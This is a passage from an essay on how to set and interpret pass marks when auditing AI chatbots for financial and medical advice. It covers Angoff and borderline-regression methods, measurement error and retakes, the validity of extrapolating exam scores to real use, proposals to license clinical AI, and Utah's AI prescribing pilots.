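| Suggests keeping cash for emergencies | 1 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 |
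| Warns that investments can fall | 1 | 95% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **10** | | | | | **7.9** |

The auditor repeats this for every question, and the average becomes the pass mark for the whole test. If this question were typical, the pass mark would be 79%. Adviser A's estimates alone would give about 85% and B's about 71%, and with differences that large, a panel of three is too small for a result that matters. NCBE (2025) used more than 80 panellists from 43 jurisdictions in the studies behind its recommended range of pass marks for the NextGen bar exam.

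*An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* warns that experts may disagree because they have different candidates in mind, and that specialists may not know what a candidate at the level being examined should be able to do. The panel should therefore first agree on a written description of the barely competent candidate. It should also study the benchmark answers that the markers use. Otherwise it may set a pass mark that assumes strict marking when the markers are lenient.

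The pass mark applies to the average score, so the rule on serious errors has to stay separate. A chatbot that averages 85% could still tell some savers to break the ISA limit.

### Borderline regression

Borderline regression uses real performances instead of imagined ones. As *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* describes it, an examiner scores each candidate on a checklist and separately gives an overall verdict, such as clearly competent, borderline or clearly not competent. The exam body then fits a line relating the marks to the verdicts and uses the mark that corresponds to "borderline" as the pass mark.

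Suppose that markers score chatbot answers out of ten and also record a verdict of 0 for a clear fail, 1 for borderline or 2 for a clear pass. If the best-fitting line is

expected mark = 3 + 2.8 × verdict

then the pass mark is 3 + 2.8 × 1 = 5.8. Every answer helps to fix the line, including the clear passes and fails, so the result doesn't rest only on the few answers that markers called borderline.

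The Royal College of Emergency Medicine sets the pass marks for its practical exams in this way. For the membership exam, its *Standard setting in an OSCE* tells examiners to picture a doctor on their first day as a registrar, and for the fellowship exam, a doctor on their first day as a consultant. A description this precise would also help an Angoff panel.

Borderline regression needs many candidates, and an audit of five chatbots has only five answers to each question. An auditor could fit one line to all 300 answers from a 60-question test, but answers from the same chatbot are related, so the line will be less certain than one fitted to 300 independent answers. Fluent prose may also lead a marker to give an answer a better verdict than its content deserves, which pairs good verdicts with low marks and lowers the pass mark. For most audits it is safer to set the pass mark by the Angoff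 method before collecting any answers, and use borderline regression as a check.

### Who the barely competent chatbot would be

Examiners can picture a barely competent doctor or lawyer because they know many newly qualified ones, but there is no agreed picture of a barely competent chatbot. The auditor has to use a standard taken from elsewhere, and what a pass would mean depends on which one they choose.

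If the pass mark is based on how a newly qualified adviser would score, a pass supports the claim that the chatbot answers such questions about as well as someone the public may already pay for advice. On the ISA question, that pass mark was 7.9 points. It would be lower if it were based on a web search. A saver who looked up the limit would get four points for learning that it is £20,000 and that £25,000 is too much, but would not learn how the timing of their own plans affects the choice.

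Many people would otherwise get no advice, so a chatbot could fall short of an adviser and still leave them better off. A marking guide can't measure that benefit, because there is no answer to mark when someone gets no advice. An auditor would have to compare what people do with and without the chatbot. Bean and colleagues did this in a study of health advice that used models from 2024. People who consulted a model were no better at naming a relevant condition than people who used whatever they normally would. Bad advice can be worse than none, so the limit on serious errors should not be relaxed even if the pass mark is lowered.

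Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, object to basing the standard on how a weak subgroup of candidates would perform. They propose asking instead what minimum performance is acceptable from every candidate. Experts can then decide, without imagining who or what is answering, that any answer about a £25,000 ISA must mention the limit. This suits chatbots better than the usual approach, but experts who think only about what is desirable could set a pass mark that most practising advisers would miss. Having a few practitioners answer the same questions would show whether they had.

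### Scores close to the pass mark

Suppose a chatbot's true score is 72 and the pass mark is 70. A 15-question test might have a standard error of about 5. With a standard error of 5, the true score is 0.4 standard errors above the pass mark, so the chatbot will fail 34% of the time. With four times as many questions, the standard error would fall to 2.5 and the chatbot would still fail about one time in five.

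Some exam bodies raise the pass mark to allow for error. According to the General Medical Council's *Understanding your results*, the pass mark for PLAB 2, the exam for doctors who qualified abroad, is the sum of the stations' pass marks plus one standard error of measurement. The table shows how the same adjustment would affect the chatbot's result.

| True score | Chance of passing at 70 | Chance of passing at 75 |
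|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 65 | 16% | 2% |
| 68 | 34% | 8% |
| 72 | 66% | 27% |
| 75 | 84% | 50% |
| 80 | 98% | 84% |

The higher mark stops most of the wrongful passes, but a chatbot that deserves to pass with 72 now fails nearly three times in four. Whether the higher mark is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Albanese notes that a candidate who wrongly fails a bar exam has to sit it again, starts work later and often goes further into debt, while a wrongful pass harms clients. Wrongly failing a chatbot costs its maker sales and may deprive people of cheap, useful advice. A chatbot that wrongly passes can harm many more people than one incompetent lawyer could, because every user gets the same product.

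The auditor can turn this judgement into a rule. Passing the chatbot is the better choice when

probability that it meets the standard > cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail)

If a false pass is four times as bad as a false fail, the auditor should be at least 80% sure that the chatbot meets the standard before passing it. With a standard error of 5 and no other information about the chatbot, it would need to score about 74. Raising the pass mark by one standard error corresponds to 84% confidence, which is right if a false pass is about five times as bad.

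Retakes make any pass mark easier to reach by luck. A chatbot with a true score of 65 has a 16% chance of reaching 70 on one test, but a 58% chance of doing so at least once in five tests with fresh questions. An auditor who allows retakes should therefore count all the attempts by the same version of the chatbot, and publish how many there were.

### Four steps from a score to a decision

A pass justifies relying on a chatbot only if all four claims in Kane's validity argument hold. They concern scoring the answers, generalising to similar questions, extrapolating to ordinary use, and basing a decision on the result.

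An audit can make the scoring step reliable by using suitable specialists, a tested marking guide, and blind double marking. The scores for GPT-4's bar exam essays are open to doubt even at this step, because nobody marked the essays under official conditions.

The generalisation step is harder for AI than for people, because the exam questions and answers may be in a model's training data. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions are old ones from the web. A chatbot that averages 95% on those and 65% on the rest scores 71% overall. It would pass if the pass mark were 70%, but would score only about 65% on a test of new questions. The auditor should write new questions, keep them private until the test is over and retire them once they are public. The Thai bar examiners wrote their questions for the occasion. An auditor who has to reuse questions can check whether they inflate the result by comparing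 scores on them with scores on new questions of similar difficulty.

Examiners can also rely on the order in which people learn. A lawyer who can explain an unusual trust almost certainly knows what a will does, so examiners can infer a lot about a candidate's basic knowledge from correct answers to a few hard questions. Chatbots' abilities may be much more uneven. One might calculate a complicated tax bill correctly and then quote last year's allowance. Partly because people's abilities can be uneven too, PLAB 2 requires candidates to pass a minimum number of stations as well as reach a total score. An audit can also set a pass mark for each subject, but each subject then needs enough questions to support its own result.

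### Exam scores and real use

Most claims that a chatbot is as good as a professional fail when they extrapolate from exam results to real work. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and leaves out most irrelevant ones, whereas a real client may not know which facts matter.

The study by Bean and colleagues gives the clearest evidence, because the same 2024 models did far worse when members of the public used them than when the models were given full descriptions of the medical problems. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, but even a high exam score can't show whether they are.

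A similar contrast in finance is much weaker evidence. PLANADVISER's *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams* reports two tests of models from around 2025. In one, Goodfin, an investment platform, and an academic at New York University gave 23 models a mock version of the hardest exam for chartered financial analysts. Certified graders marked the essays, and the best models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, passed. In the other, EncorEstate Plans, which sells estate-planning software to advisers, put 46 of its customers' common questions to four free chatbots. Google's AI Mode got a D or F on 61% of the questions and ChatGPT on 48%.

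But EncorEstate gave an F for missing answers as well as wrong ones. Google's tool answered only 19 questions, so 27 of its 28 low grades were for questions it had left out. ChatGPT left out 17, which accounts for most of its 22 low grades. The two best chatbots, Claude and Perplexity, got an F on only 4% and 7% of the questions. The chatbots may have skipped questions because they received a long list at once, which few clients would send. The two tests also used different models, subjects and graders, and both sponsors had something to sell. Together, the tests don't show that a model that passes the exam will answer clients badly.

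An auditor can measure the gap directly by testing one version of a chatbot in three ways. First, experts mark its answers to questions that contain all the facts. They then mark its conversations with an actor who has the same problem but reveals some facts only when asked, as the trainee doctors could when they played patients for Google's AI co-clinician. Finally, ordinary people with a similar problem use the chatbot and write down what they would do, and a specialist judges their plans. If the scores are 85%, 80% and 50%, the chatbot asks good questions, but people misunderstand or ignore its answers. If they are 85%, 50% and 50%, the chatbot doesn't ask enough questions.

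### How long a pass should last

A chatbot may be running on a different model a month after it passes, whereas a lawyer changes little in the month after passing the bar exam. Rerunning the whole audit after every update would cost too much, but the auditor can test each new version on a private set of perhaps 60 questions. If the new version does clearly worse on them than the old one, or makes a serious error that the old one didn't, the pass should lapse until the auditor repeats the full audit. Even without an update, a pass should have an end date, because the law and the web pages the chatbot searches will change.

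A pass for the invented test might therefore read: "In October 2026, the free version of this chatbot, with web search on, averaged 78% on 60 new questions about British savings and tax. Twelve advisers had set a pass mark of 75% for the work of a newly qualified adviser, including an allowance for error. No answer contained a serious error, so the true rate of serious errors is probably below 5%. The result applies only to single questions that state all the relevant facts. It expires on 5 April 2027, or earlier if the model changes." This is too long for a headline, but without the conditions readers would assume that the pass covers far more than the auditor tested.

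### The case for treating AI like a trainee

Professions don't rely on exams alone. A new doctor has passed many exams but still works under supervision, and is given more freedom as senior doctors see how they perform. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), the health policy researchers Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra propose supervising clinical AI in the same way.

They start from a weakness in current US regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health institute where Bressman is a fellow, gives the example of CT-reading software, whose performance a company can measure on a fixed set of tasks. A general model might interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and then advise on living with diabetes, which is closer to what a clinician does.

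CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead* describes the proposal, under which a developer would apply for a licence for its base model and the licensing authority would define what the model may do. The model would have to reach minimum scores in the permitted areas, practise under supervision at an accredited clinic for a period, and then sit regular retests. According to Penn LDI, a regulator could restrict, suspend or revoke the licence. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable while the licence was restricted or the work was high-risk, and the developer would become liable as the system gained independence in lower-risk work.

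Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter, who write on health policy, endorsed licensing AI, especially systems that plan and carry out tasks without human supervision. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US think tank, would have states license AI as a provider of care. It would also require insurance comparable to malpractice cover and give patients a right to human review.

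Supervised practice is attractive under Kane's argument because it tests extrapolation directly. Unlike an exam, it lets supervisors see real patients who forget symptoms and misread advice, and stop a mistake before it does harm.

In their accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a clever thought experiment. The editorial's summary raises two difficulties, which are deciding who is responsible for a licensed system and finding regulators with enough expertise. Responsibility is hard to assign because a hospital might add its own instructions to one company's software, which runs another company's model, and a harmful answer could come from any of the three.

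The comparison with a trainee is also imperfect. A junior doctor usually remembers a correction when seeing the next patient. A model generally goes on making the mistake until its developer changes something, and the new version may have new faults. A model can also repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used, whereas a hospital's trainees make different ones. These differences are reasons to keep each licence narrow and tie it to one version, but not to skip the supervised stage.

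### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has gone further towards this than the people who proposed it might have expected. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a professional regulator to relax a state rule temporarily for one company. In January 2026 it began with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Bressman said the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. The state rejects that description, and the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page states that an agreement is neither a licence nor an endorsement, and that a licensed physician remains the prescriber of record.

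Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a controlled test of safety. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page records that, after about three months, a clinician was still authorising every renewal, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* treats the early agreement figures with caution because Doctronic's own physicians did the checking. The state originally let Doctronic move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total. It has since raised this to 250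 in each group of medicines, so good results on common drugs can no longer mask poor results on others.

The acne pilot, which started on 5 October 2026 and runs for a year, lets AI issue a first prescription. Adults with mild or moderate acne answer questions and scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels. The app must refer severe cases and pregnant or breastfeeding patients to a person.

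Human oversight loosens in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, until the pilot has covered about 500 patients. After that, physicians check only a sample. Accounts differ on the details. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. The state's page and the company's plan, quoted in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026), both specify two physicians who review each prescription independently in the first stage, and a monthly sample of 10% in the last.

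To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, however long a stage has lasted. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so the sampling stage can't begin before 28 December 2026.

This is a pass mark, but 100 patients is a small sample for one so high. An AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would still reach 95 out of 100 about 29% of the time. The state asks on its page for results "across hundreds of cases", which would be more reliable, but the first stage would include that many cases only if patients had several prescriptions each. Finding no serious harm in 100 patients would also be weak evidence of safety, since it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

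A high rate of agreement may not show that the AI chooses treatments well. The physicians review a prescription the AI has already written, and approving it is easier than choosing the same one unprompted. If most patients with ordinary acne would get the same cream anyway, two doctors prescribing by habit would also agree often. The state could have physicians choose a treatment for a random sample of the first 100 patients before seeing the AI's choice, and publish agreement separately for the less common treatments. Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases needs the same check. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. The adviser is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The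 state plans to have outside auditors and academic groups examine the decision records, which would help.

In the last stage, the sample may be too small to catch a new fault quickly. If the AI wrote 500 prescriptions a month and 2% were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss every error in 36% of months. Physicians will also review every case with a side effect or a referral, but a useless prescription may cause neither. Errors are most likely just after an update, so a larger sample for the next month or two would catch more of them.

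Federal law is another obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and questioned whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, examine the FDA's role in the Doctronic pilot, which covers a much longer list of drugs, including anticlotting agents.

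Even so, the acne pilot gives the state a better basis for its decision than most chatbot audits would. The state is observing the product with the patients who will use it, on a narrow task where a wrong choice usually does little lasting harm, so it has to extrapolate very little. A successful pilot would support letting this system treat mild acne in adults. Fadul, the company's adviser, hopes to extend it to patients aged 13 and over and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Each of those uses would need its own test, because a good record with acne creams is almost no evidence that the AI would recognise a kidney infection.
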